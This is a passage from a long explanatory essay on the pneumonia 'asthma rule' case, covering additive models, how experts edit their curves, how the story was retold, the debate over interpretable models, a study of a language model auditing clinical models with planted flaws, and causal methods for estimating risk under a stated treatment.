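Much of the GA2M's advantage over logistic regression seems to come from its curves. The logistic regression used age bands, such as 69 to 72 years, and other ranges that medical experts had chosen. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

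The ranking does not depend on this one split. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), including Caruana, averaged results over five random splits of the same records. A GAM built from boosted trees scored 0.853, a random forest 0.845 and logistic regression 0.837. The GA2M's advantage over the plain GAM, 0.003, is too small to mean much, but using readable additive models clearly did not reduce accuracy on these records.

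### What the curves showed

Asthma lowered the predicted risk of death in the 2015 model, as it had in the 1990s. The 2015 paper shows the effect in a graph but doesn't give a number. Chronic lung disease and chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues said they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed that earlier and more aggressive care explained the lower risk.

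The chest pain term may have a different explanation. The 2015 paper calls the variable "history of chest pain", which suggests an old heart complaint. Cooper and colleagues listed it in 1997 as "pleuritic" chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing caused by inflammation around the lungs. By that description, it is a symptom of the pneumonia and only weak evidence of heart disease. The pain may still have brought people to hospital sooner. Or patients who were confused or very frail may have been less likely to mention it, so those with recorded chest pain tended to be well enough to report it. In that case, patients with chest pain could also have a lower risk when treated at home, and deleting the term would discard useful information.

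The 1997 list counts any blood urea nitrogen level below 29 as normal, and MediQual stored both normal results and missing tests as zeros. Caruana and colleagues attributed the reduced risk of patients with a zero to doctors not ordering the test for people who looked healthy, but many of these patients had probably been tested and had normal levels. In that case, their low risk reflects healthy kidneys at least as much as their doctors' decisions about testing.

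The same coding explains the gap in recorded heart rates between 40 and 120. The model's risk curve was high for very slow and very fast heart rates, but Caruana and colleagues were unsure what risk it should predict in between. The 1997 list treats rates up to 124 as normal, so the natural answer is the curve's value at zero. A physician whose patient had a heart rate of 80 would have to enter zero, because the model had no patient data at 80.

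The variable names also need checking. The 1997 list has systolic blood pressure, but the 2015 list has diastolic, the lower of the two readings, in its place. The model assigns sharply higher risk to values between 20 and 50, which would be low for a diastolic reading but catastrophic for a systolic one. A clinician would need to know which reading the model used before redrawing this curve from medical knowledge.

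### The age curve and the warning about causes

The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. It also has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop above 100. To explain the jumps, Caruana and colleagues suggested that people who had retired at about 65 might have had different insurance and different habits of seeking care, and that doctors might have treated patients over 85 differently. They thought the drop above 100 was probably not real, because few patients were that old and the error bars were wide.

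Details like these are part of why they warned against reading the curves causally. They wrote that a jump or drop could come from a real cause, but also from overfitting, correlation or interaction with other variables in the model, or an unmeasured factor.

Another reason for caution, given by Chang and colleagues, is that the training method itself affects the shape of the curves. They trained several kinds of GAM on records of 24,508 intensive care patients. The tree-based models showed dips in the risk of death at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. The researchers thought these were probably thresholds at which doctors step up treatment, so that patients just above a threshold do better than those just below. If so, treatment produced the dips, just as it is usually thought to have produced the asthma rule.

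The researchers then ran a test with a known answer, keeping the patients' real findings but generating new outcomes from a model whose blood pressure curve was smooth. The tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. So at least some of the dips in the curves fitted to real data could come from the method, and so could the jumps at 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

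The same researchers made this test systematic by generating outcomes from five kinds of model in turn and measuring how closely each method recovered the true curves. They scored each method from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, and kept its lowest score of the five. The table shows the results for the pneumonia records beside the AUCs on the real outcomes.

| Method | AUC on real outcomes | Worst score for recovering known curves |
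|---|---|---|
| Fused lasso (favors flat stretches) | 0.853 | 64.4 |
| Boosted trees, variables in turn | 0.853 | 40.0 |
| Splines | 0.852 | 3.6 |
| Boosted trees, best variable first | 0.847 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0.837 | 0 |

Splines predicted deaths almost exactly as well as the leading methods but were far worse at recovering the curves. Boosted trees that cycle through the variables one at a time, the approach behind the 2015 model, ranked in the middle. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a curve has the right shape.

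Correlated variables are one reason additive models disagree. When two variables carry much the same information, a fitting method that always picks the most useful variable next may attribute the whole effect to one and leave the other's curve flat, while a method that takes the variables in turn tends to split the effect between them. Chang and colleagues found this with criminal records from Florida, where one additive model showed a clear effect of race on predicted reoffending and another, nearly as accurate, showed almost none. They warn that the apparently unbiased model may have moved the effect into other variables. An asthma curve could likewise look harmless because other variables had absorbed the effect.

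In the pneumonia data, the problem is worse than correlation because the count of ten illnesses includes asthma. Suppose a logistic regression has a weight of −0.2 on asthma and +0.1 on the count. Adding 0.3 to the weights of all ten illnesses and subtracting 0.3 from the weight of the count leaves every prediction unchanged, but asthma now has a weight of +0.1 and the count −0.2. In both versions, having asthma lowers a patient's log odds by 0.1, but a reader looking for a minus sign on asthma would miss this in the second. The same shift is possible in a GAM, since its terms can be straight lines. The asthma term in the 2015 model was negative, but to find the full effect of asthma, a reader has to add the change in the count's term when the count rises by one.

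### Repairing a neural network

Caruana and colleagues name three ways the project could have corrected its networks for asthma. One was to retrain them without any asthmatic patients. If a physician then entered "no" for asthma and left it out of the count of illnesses, an asthmatic patient would get the same prediction as a non-asthmatic patient with the same findings. This removes the asthma effect fairly cleanly but assumes that asthma makes no difference.

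Another option was to delete the asthma variable and retrain on everyone. This has limited effect because the asthmatics and their low death rate are still in the data. In the invented hospital from earlier, 6% of 1,000 asthmatics and 11% of 9,000 other patients died. Suppose that 600 of the asthmatics and 900 of the other patients wheeze, and that wheezing itself has no effect on risk.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
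|---|---|---|---|
| Wheezing | 1,500 | 135 | 9.0% |
| Not wheezing | 8,500 | 915 | 10.8% |

A model trained without the asthma variable treats wheezing as protective, giving it a weight of −0.20, nearly a third of the original −0.66 for asthma. It still underestimates the risk for wheezing patients with asthma, and now also underestimates it for those without asthma. Chronic lung disease could pick up part of the asthma effect in the same way. The error is also harder to spot, since fewer people would be surprised by a small negative weight on wheezing.

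Deleting the asthma variable is almost pointless because the count of illnesses still includes asthma. Subtracting the other nine illnesses from the count gives 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 for anyone else, so a network could reconstruct the variable exactly. Even logistic regression could do it by putting a weight of −0.66 on the count and adding 0.66 to the weight of each of the other nine. Anyone deleting asthma would also have to delete or recalculate the count.

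The last option was to relabel every asthmatic in the training data as having died. The network would then give asthmatics a very high score and recommend admission. But its output would no longer be a risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues concede that this confuses care with dying. In the invented hospital, recorded deaths would rise from 1,050 to 1,990.

### Setting a term to zero, or redrawing it

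An additive model allows a more direct repair, because someone can change the asthma term without changing the other 55. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting it to zero or using expert knowledge to redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

A hypothetical asthmatic aged 45 is at a hospital with an average risk of about 10%. Her baseline is −2.20, her age adds −0.27, asthma adds −0.59 and her other findings add −1.60, for a total of −4.66. The age figure comes from the 2015 model and the rest are invented. The redrawn value for asthma in the table, +0.32, is the centred form of the +0.36 that asthma would have had if all the asthmatics had received ordinary hospital care.

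| Asthma term | Total log odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| As learned, −0.59 | −4.66 | 0.9% |
| Set to zero | −4.07 | 1.7% |
| Redrawn, +0.32 | −3.75 | 2.3% |

With the 1% threshold that the project's clinicians wanted, she goes home under the learned model but stays in hospital under either repair. Zeroing the asthma term also removes the +0.07 that the model adds for patients without asthma, so the predicted risk for someone with the same findings but no asthma drops from 1.8% to 1.7%.

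Caruana and colleagues say that removing a term does not bias the predictions overall, because every term averages zero. This is very nearly true in the invented hospital. If asthma were the model's only variable, setting its term to zero would give everyone a predicted risk of 10.4%, compared with an actual death rate of 10.5%.

Setting the asthma term to zero may not remove the whole effect of the asthmatics' care. If training split that effect among asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease, the parts in the other two terms remain. Retraining the model afterwards would make this worse, because it would again use other variables to account for these patients' survival.

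### GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a browser-based tool for making such edits without writing code. It displays one curve at a time. The user can select part of the curve and drag it up or down, flatten it, join two points with a straight line, force it to keep rising, or delete the effect. Beside the curve, the tool shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy and which other characteristics the affected patients share. It records each edit, with space for the reasons, and the user has to confirm every edit before saving.

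The team, which included Caruana, used the tool on the pneumonia records with a physician. They flattened the drop in risk above age 100 because they had no good evidence that such patients were safer. The tool showed that this edit affected 28 of the 5,000 loaded patients, disproportionately women, and lowered accuracy by 0.0004. They then smoothed the jump in risk at age 86 so that slightly younger patients would not miss out on care.

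They set the asthma term to zero. Wang and colleagues call this conservative, because one could argue that asthmatics should have a higher risk than average, and say further experiments are needed to decide.

They also edited a model, trained on 26,564 patients at a large hospital, that predicts whether children will need treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped at temperatures of 103 to 104°F. They suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether medicine brought the fever down, which delayed treatment beyond the period the model covered. The physician flattened this dip and smoothed out others at higher temperatures, because a child whose temperature fell within one might not trigger a warning and could die. The team also raised the predicted risk at very low blood pressures, even though many of those readings were probably errors.

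These edits reflect medical knowledge, but also the physician's preference for treating some children unnecessarily over missing one with sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they would have edited differently for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms the greater danger. Editing for such preferences is a sensible way to design a warning, but the edited score is no longer simply an estimate of risk, and a hospital that treated it as one could be misled.

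People looking at the same curve can also disagree about what to do with it. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model of loan repayment that rated applicants with almost no debt as slightly less likely to repay. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five still removed it, one of them because he did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant preferred retraining a model to editing it by hand because retraining seemed more objective, and one worried that anyone could "add whatever relationship they want".

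The accuracy display can't settle such disputes about asthma because the learned value scores better than a safer one on any test that uses these records. In the invented hospital, zeroing the asthma term gives asthmatics a risk of 10.4%, which is neither their 6% risk under current care nor their 20% risk at home. For the model to predict 20%, an editor would have to set the term to about +0.77, a number that appears nowhere in the records. Even then, the model's other terms would describe the risk of dying in hospital.

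## How the story was retold, and whether interpretable models prevent such errors

The 2015 paper describes the asthma rule in a few paragraphs of its introduction, as a reason for wanting readable models. Other writers soon retold it on its own. By the end of 2017 it had appeared in the medical journal JAMA and in the New York Times Magazine, where Kuang (2017) called it a "legendary allegory" among machine-learning researchers in *Can AI Be Taught to Explain Itself?* In most versions, asthmatics survived because of the care they got. The versions differ on which program learned the rule, who kept the neural network away from patients, and how certain the explanation is.

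### From a prediction to an instruction

Caruana and colleagues stated the rule as a link between asthma and a lower risk of death. In 2016, Aaron Bornstein wrote in the science magazine Nautilus that one of the rules "instructed doctors" to send home pneumonia patients who had asthma. In *The Alignment Problem*, a book about machine learning and human values, Christian (2020) made this advice part of the rule, ending it with "you should treat them as an outpatient".

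The project deliberately avoided the words "home" and "admit" in its predictions. In later retellings the program gives bad advice, but the original program made a correct prediction about inpatients. The bad advice would have come from people using that prediction to decide who needed a hospital bed.

Bornstein also wrote that sending asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care was "hospital policy", and that these patients almost never developed severe complications. But the MedisGroups records came from 78 hospitals, which are unlikely to have shared a policy, and 5.4% of the asthmatics died, according to a figure published the next year.

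### The discovery and the decision

Christian gives the most detailed account of the discovery. In that account, Ambrosino noticed the rule one night while training his model and showed it to Caruana, and they took it to the next group meeting, where the doctors explained it. Kuang writes that another graduate student noticed that asthmatics did better in the data, and doesn't mention a rule learner. Kuang also presents the decision not to use the neural network as Caruana's own. Someone on the staff of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center asked him whether they should start using it, and he said no because he didn't understand what it did inside and was afraid. In the 2015 paper, the decision appears to be the project's. Both accounts could be true, but Kuang and Christian both quote Caruana, so they add detail to his recollections but don't independently confirm them.

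Some versions attribute the asthma finding to the neural network instead of the rule learner. Nave, in an undated article for the computer company Dell, wrote that the network predicted patients' risk of death "with 98.5 percent accuracy" and recommended treating asthmatics at home. The accuracy figure may come from the 1997 finding that fewer than 1.5% of patients died in the group that most models rated safest. If so, it is the survival rate of a low-risk group, not the network's accuracy over all 4,352 test patients. A summary of Christian's book on the forum LessWrong lists a neural network that learned that asthma reduced "the risk of pneumonia", although the passages it quotes describe a rule-based model and the risk of dying. Shaywitz (2020), in *'The Alignment Problem' Review*, mentions only "an algorithm" and puts the number of patients at more than 15,000.

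Caruana himself became less sure that the networks had learned the pattern. His wording changed from "certainly" in 2015 to "pretty sure" in a February 2017 talk, and then to "probably" in the August 2017 slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017).

No version of the story describes a real patient with asthma being sent home because of a model's prediction. The 2015 paper and the August slides both state that the project used logistic regression instead of the neural networks. This may only mean that the researchers preferred logistic regression for their planned trial, though a reader could take it to mean that doctors used the model on patients.

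### The death rates behind the rule

In the JAMA article *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine*, Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini (2017) gave death rates of 5.4% for pneumonia patients with asthma and 11.3% for those without. The 2015 paper had not reported the size of this difference. Cabitza and his colleagues thanked Caruana for sharing unpublished results, which are probably the source of both rates.

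If the rates cover all 14,199 patients, the 1,542 deaths imply that roughly 1,000 patients had recorded asthma. About 5.4% of asthmatics died, compared with 11.3% of other patients, and a gap that large in a group of this size is very unlikely to be chance. The odds ratio is 0.45 (−0.80 in log odds), close to the 0.41 that the Cleveland Clinic team found for infections in American hospitals in 2012. These figures are not adjusted for age or other findings, so a model with 46 variables could give asthma a smaller weight.

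Cabitza and colleagues were less careful about the explanation. They wrote that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care "at the hospitals hosting this study", though no hospital hosted it and the records don't include treatment. They also wrote that the researchers ruled out asthma as a protective factor. But according to Caruana, the doctors offered a likely explanation based on experience. Later clinical studies have not ruled out a protective immune response.

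| Version | What learned the rule | Why asthmatics did well | What happened to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues, 2015 | Rule learner; the networks "certainly" did too | They usually went straight to intensive care | Networks rejected, logistic regression used |
| Nautilus, 2016 | A program producing readable rules | Hospital policy sent them to intensive care | Not stated |
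| Caruana, February 2017 | Rule learner; he was "pretty sure" about the network | They came in sooner and got aggressive care, possibly intensive care | Network not used |
| Cabitza and colleagues, July 2017 | A "decision support system" | They usually went straight to intensive care | Not stated |
| Caruana, August 2017 | Rule learner; the network "probably" did too | They came in sooner, got aggressive care and often went to intensive care | Logistic regression used |
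| Kuang, November 2017 | A student noticed the pattern in the data | They got the best care the hospital could offer | Caruana refused to let staff use the network |
| Christian, 2020 | Ambrosino's rule-based model | They "probably" went straight to intensive care | Network not used |
| Nave, undated | Neural network | Doctors treated them more aggressively | Researchers recommended rule-based models |

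### The argument for readable models

Caruana's August slides begin with a hypothetical hospital that has data on a million patients, with thousands of good clinical variables. A model trained on this data has an AUC of 0.95 on held-out patients. Caruana argues that the model isn't safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. As evidence, he cites the asthma rule, which was discovered through a readable program rather than through testing.

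In his February talk, he also argues that an insurance company deciding how much money to set aside for future care needs to know who will survive under the care they will actually get. A model that counts asthma as lowering the risk is right for that purpose but dangerous for deciding whom to admit. Nothing in the data or the model marks the asthma term as a mistake, so no check that uses only the records can find it. Someone has to examine the term with a particular use in mind, which is much easier if the model has a separate term for asthma.

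Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful variables such as age or number of past arrests. The pneumonia results support this, since no method clearly outperformed the others in 1997 and the additive models of 2015 were at least as accurate as random forests.

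She adds that interpreting a model can eventually make it more accurate by revealing problems in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. The pneumonia project could have gained in the same way, since a readable curve led Caruana and colleagues to notice that nobody had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120.

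Rudin also gives a technical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that predict almost equally well. If this set of models is large and varied enough, it probably contains some simple ones. However, having so many models also makes it harder to learn from reading one of them, since equally accurate models can have quite different curves, as Chang and colleagues found.

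She proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The ban would depend heavily on what counts as "equally well". In the PORT study, for example, the best network's AUC was 0.012 higher than that of a set of 35 rules, a difference that was not significant. A regulator could reasonably treat the two as equal, while a company selling the network could cite the difference as evidence that its model was better.

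### Explaining a black box afterwards

Not everyone who tells the story concludes that the model itself must be readable. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, whom Nave interviewed, calls the asthma case his favorite illustration of the danger of deferring to AI decisions. His method, LIME, helps explain models that people can't read by making changes to a single case and recording which of them alter the model's output most. If a network had learned the asthma pattern, LIME would probably show that an asthmatic's predicted risk was low partly because of her asthma. Ribeiro considers such explanations a step in the right direction but not a solution. Someone deciding whether to adopt a model needs to know about all its decisions, and LIME explains one at a time.

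Rudin thinks that explanations of this kind should not be used for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. An explanation can also reproduce the black box's predictions using different variables. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS might not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same result. An explanation of a pneumonia network could similarly attribute a low score to wheezing when the network had used asthma.

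One of Rudin's examples weakens her case. Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays and found that it was using the word "portable", which showed what kind of machine had taken the image. Rudin writes that this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, but Zech and colleagues noticed it in a black-box model.

### Errors that look plausible

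The asthma rule was easy to catch because it was absurd. An interpretable model shows every pattern equally clearly, but readers will only question the ones that conflict with what they already believe.

Good care can distort a model's weights without making them look wrong. In the Swiss data, 12.5% of pneumonia patients with heart failure died in hospital, compared with 9.4% of similar patients without it. A model that used only heart failure would give it a weight of +0.32. Suppose, with an invented figure, that doctors were already giving these patients extra care and that 25% would have died without it. The weight for admission decisions should then be about +1.17. A doctor reading the model would see that heart failure raises the risk and accept the weight, even though it understates the danger by more than many weights that look wrong. The asthma error was noticeable only because the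 effect of care was strong enough to change the sign of the weight.

People are also good at finding reasons for patterns that may not be real. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues thought the drop in risk above age 100 was probably not real. Two years later, Caruana suggested to Kuang that doctors might make a special effort to get a patient of 100 through another year. That could be true, but the same records aren't enough to distinguish such an effect from chance.

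Advocates of readable models can answer that a black box hides absurd errors as well as plausible ones, and that catching some is better than catching none. The additive model did expose suspicious terms for chest pain and heart disease that the rule learner had missed. This is a good reason to prefer a readable model when accuracy is equal, but it gives less support for trusting a model because experts have read it and found nothing odd.

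### What reading a model leaves open

The doctors recognized that the rule was dangerous but could only guess what had caused it. They also could not have learned from the model what an asthmatic's risk would be at home. Answering either question requires knowing how treatment affects patients.

Cabitza and colleagues agreed that readable rules had helped to expose the problem in the pneumonia study, but they wanted regulators to require proof that a decision aid improves clinically important outcomes compared with usual care. A physician can know exactly how a model calculates its score without knowing whether patients do better when doctors follow it.

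Caruana replies that the most informative data would be unethical to collect, so researchers have to learn from existing records and must check what a model has learned before it affects anyone. This is a strong argument for inspecting a model before a trial. Inspection doesn't replace the trial, which can be less dangerous than sending patients home at random. Cooper and colleagues, for example, had outlined a test of a decision aid. Inspecting the model and running such a trial would catch different errors.

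In *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?* (2017), McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues responded to the JAMA article. They accepted that its concerns might be appropriate but argued that they were not specific to machine learning. The asthma case supports their argument. Neural networks made the error harder to see, but by Caruana's account the project's logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

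Others doubt that readability is worth pursuing on large problems. In Bornstein's Nautilus article, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton pointed out that researchers disagree about what "interpretable" means. He suggested that with enormous datasets they could "place faith in empirical success", since machine learning is partly meant to use more variables than a person could keep track of. This is reasonable for many tasks, but it would not have exposed the asthma error, because the pattern also held among the pneumonia patients available for testing.

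Readable models also don't exist for every task. Kuang notes that Caruana's curves would not help with recognizing faces, where the inputs are pixels. Rudin's answer is a type of network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture, such as the head or throat, with parts of training images, and can show which parts it compared. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. A person can check whether the network compared the right part of the bird, but a doctor looking at a similar display for an X-ray would still have to know whether the similarity was related to the disease.

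### People who see only the prediction

In his August slides, Caruana says the only solution is to put humans "in the machine learning loop". It matters a great deal where in the loop they are. In the Pittsburgh project, researchers and doctors discussed a single strange rule at a meeting, whereas an emergency physician would have seen one patient and a label of "low risk".

Cabitza and colleagues describe two experiments suggesting that doctors in this position often go along with a computer's mistakes. In one, 30 internal medicine residents diagnosed electrocardiograms correctly 57% of the time without help and 48% of the time when shown inaccurate computer diagnoses. In the other, 50 people read mammograms with and without marks from a program that looks for signs of cancer. When the marks were present, the share of cancers that the more skilled readers detected on difficult images fell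 by 14%.

Neither experiment tested readable models, and showing the residents how the computer reached its diagnosis might have helped them. But the results suggest it is risky to rely mainly on the physician at the bedside to catch such errors. She has a few minutes, and her asthmatic patient may look well. Someone who reviews the whole model before it is used has time to ask why it predicts a lower risk for asthmatics, and can correct it for every later patient.

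Models with many inputs also make data-entry errors more likely. Rudin calculates that if people make a typing error in 1% of entries, over half of all COMPAS forms, which have more than 130 items, will contain at least one. At the same error rate, a physician entering the 46 pneumonia variables would make at least one mistake for about 37% of patients, compared with about 9% for the nine variables of PCLR.

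### Language models as readers

Reading a model with 56 curves and surfaces takes time and medical knowledge, and some of the people who developed additive models have tried using large language models to do it. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) worked with additive models because they can be split into graphs that a language model can process separately and then summarize. They report that the language model can use its background knowledge to point out effects that contradict what is known, suggest reasons for them and propose repairs. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) released TalkToEBM, software for this purpose. Caruana co-wrote both papers.

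This is roughly what the Pittsburgh doctors did with the asthma rule. But the rule is a poor test of whether a language model can spot such errors, and a fair test would use errors that nobody has written about. By August 2023 the asthma story had been in print for eight years, in research papers, a medical journal, the press and a popular book. A language model trained on a broad sample of published text has very probably seen it many times, including the explanation about intensive care. If the model flags a negative weight on asthma, it may simply be repeating the story. It might also repeat the explanation with more confidence than the evidence allows, since most retellings do.

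### A test with planted errors

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, ran such a test. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. They trained a logistic regression, an additive model, boosted trees and a neural network to predict death six months after a stroke, and the same four types of model to predict death or dependency. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models. One underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, one had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary value, and one reversed the effect of a known risk factor.

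The reversed factors most resemble the asthma rule. If drowsiness on arrival had added 1 to a patient's log odds, it now subtracted 1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined all 32 models three times each without being told which were flawed. It could only invent patients, submit their findings and get back the predicted log odds.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. When the flaw was a reversed factor, it found it in 21 of 24 runs. All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression in which the reversed factor had an effect of only 0.29. The reversals it caught had effects between 0.44 and 1.75. The gap between asthmatics and other patients in the pneumonia records, 0.80 before adjustment, is well inside that range.

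This weakens one argument for readable models, which is that nobody could tell what else the Pittsburgh networks had learned. Astra took a median of 16 minutes to examine a model, using only its predictions. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws without a language model. However, they wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw, and they gave it a list of ten factors known to affect stroke outcomes.

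Liu and Yang also asked Astra to write a simpler formula that imitates each model. On average, the formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log odds, which makes them more faithful than Rudin's criticism of explanations would suggest. But they had a median of 128 terms, and Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not understand one at a glance.

False alarms were the main weakness. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't found in the model at all. Claims that a factor pointed the wrong way failed more often, in 91 of the 113 cases that could be checked, and Liu and Yang could find no basis for 62 of those 91. Models without planted flaws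 drew more reports than the flawed ones, an average of 17 per run against 10. Additive models, the kind Caruana recommends, drew the most, because their curves are made of many small steps. A hospital using such an auditor would have to check a long list of reports to find a problem that mattered.

Some conditions were favorable. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and the flaws were large. The study also covered only one language model and one dataset. The stroke trial is public and much analyzed, so Astra may have learned its results beforehand. It can't have learned which flaws the researchers had planted, but the task required knowledge of which factors make a stroke more dangerous. That knowledge may not exist for a rare disease or a new treatment.

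Unlike the asthma pattern, which exists in patients' records, the flaws Liu and Yang planted existed only in the models, so comparing predictions with what happened to patients would have helped expose them. When Astra flagged relationships in the unflawed models as unexpected, Liu and Yang tested whether each one also held in patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% did, against 6% for randomly chosen pairs of variables. The asthma rule would very likely have passed this test if doctors went on treating asthmatics as before, and would then have counted as a possible discovery.

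## Predicting risk under a stated treatment: methods and medical models since the 2010s

A hospital that wants a model to guide admission decisions today must first decide which treatment the predicted risk assumes. Since the 2010s, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out when risk under a chosen treatment can be estimated from existing records and how to test those estimates.

### Four meanings of "risk"

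In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) write that "risk" can mean at least four things when patients may start a treatment after the prediction. Their example is 2,045 Dutch patients with kidney failure who were starting dialysis, some of whom later received a transplant. The table gives the paper's estimates for a 50-year-old on hemodialysis.

| Ten-year risk | Estimate |
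|---|---|
| Death, with transplants as available as in recent years | 43% |
| Death before any transplant | 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |
| Death if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |

Only the last figure can help someone decide whether to offer a transplant. The other three depend on who was getting kidneys at the time and would change if surgeons allocated kidneys differently. Like the 43% figure, the Pittsburgh predictions reflected the care patients were getting at the time.

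The 43% figure is still the right answer for a patient who asks about her prospects under current practice. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call it overstated and misleading to conclude that any prediction model without a causal basis may be futile or harmful. They point out that such models are meant to predict how likely an outcome is, not whether changing a risk factor would change it. This is a fair defense of models used to inform patients, but it doesn't cover models used to decide who gets a hospital bed.

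Many published models leave unclear which treatment their predicted risk assumes. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models of death on dialysis. Five of the studies did not report how they handled transplants. Another five stopped following patients at the transplant, which implies that they meant to predict the risk of death without one, but none explained this.

### Three conditions

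Schulam and Saria gave two conditions for estimating such a risk from ordinary records: consistency and no unmeasured confounders. Van Geloven and colleagues add a third, positivity, meaning that every kind of patient sometimes received the treatment.

Consistency requires a well-defined treatment. "Care at home" could mean antibiotics and a phone number to call, or daily visits from a nurse, and the death rate under one may be of little use for predicting the rate under the other.

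Researchers can detect a failure of positivity from the records by counting how many patients of each kind received the treatment. To find out whether doctors acted on something that nobody wrote down, they have to ask the people who made the treatment decisions. The Pittsburgh researchers asked their project's own doctors about the asthma rule.

### Standardization and weighting

In the invented hospital, 900 of the 1,000 asthmatics went to intensive care. The other 100 received ordinary hospital care, and 15 of them died. If those 100 were representative of all 1,000, giving every asthmatic ordinary care would have resulted in a death rate of 15%.

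Suppose instead that doctors tended to keep the milder cases out of intensive care, and that the records show how severe each case was.

| Asthmatics | Number | Received ordinary care | Deaths in ordinary care | Death rate in ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 620 | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Severe cases | 380 | 20 | 7 | 35% |

Standardization takes the death rate of each kind of patient under ordinary care and applies it to all the asthmatics of that kind:

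(620 × 10% + 380 × 35%) / 1,000 = (62 + 133) / 1,000 = 19.5%

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same figure by weighting each patient in ordinary care to also represent similar patients who went elsewhere. A mild case had an 80 in 620 chance of ordinary care, so each of the 80 counts as 620/80, or 7.75 patients. A severe case had a 20 in 380 chance, so each of the 20 counts as 19. The eight deaths among the mild cases then count as 62 and the seven among the severe cases as 133, for a total of 195 deaths in 1,000 patients.

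With dozens of variables, hardly any two patients match exactly, so researchers have to fill the gaps with a model. Standardization requires a model of who dies, given the findings and the treatment, while weighting requires a model of which patients doctors chose for each treatment. If the model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and the two methods may disagree. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* describes how standardization relates to ordinary prediction. The difference between a model's predictions with and without a treatment is an estimate of the treatment's effect, but it is valid only if the causal conditions hold.

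Both methods can also depend heavily on a few patients. Seven deaths among 20 people account for 133 of the 195 estimated deaths here, and an eighth death in that group would have raised the estimate from 19.5% to 21.4%.

The variables used for weighting don't have to appear in the finished model. Researchers could weight by severity, using test results that arrive only after admission, and still produce a model whose only input is whether the patient has asthma. It would estimate a risk of 19.5% under ordinary care for every asthmatic. But if nobody had recorded severity, the only available estimate would be 15%, which is too low, and researchers couldn't detect the error from the records.

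### Risk at home

If doctors had sent every severe case to intensive care, the records would contain no death rate for severe cases under ordinary care, and neither standardization nor weighting could estimate one. The MedisGroups records have this problem for treatment at home, because they include no patients of any kind who were treated there. Standardization therefore has no death rate to apply, and weighting would require dividing one by a probability of zero. More records of the same sort would not help, nor would a more flexible model.

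One possible source of the missing information is a trial. In *Treatment Drop-in*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) discuss adjusting a prediction model with a treatment effect taken from a source such as a trial, an approach they call pragmatic and promising. Suppose a trial had found that treatment at home doubles a pneumonia patient's odds of death. The adjustment would raise the asthmatics' risk from the observed 6% to about 11%. This is much too low for the invented hospital, where 20% of asthmatics would die if treated at home, because asthmatics gain more from hospital care than the trial's average patient. A trial would have to measure the effect in asthmatics separately, but Cooper and colleagues had ruled out sending severely ill patients home at random.

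In the PORT study, doctors treated 944 of the 2,287 patients at home. Where some doctors sent patients home and others admitted similar ones, researchers could have estimated the risk under either treatment, as long as the records contained the doctors' reasons. But probably few of the outpatients had asthma. If asthma was as common as in the MedisGroups records, about 66 of the 944 had it. Even if all 66 had survived, their true risk of death could have been as high as 4%, so the data could not have shown that it was below the clinicians' threshold of 1%.

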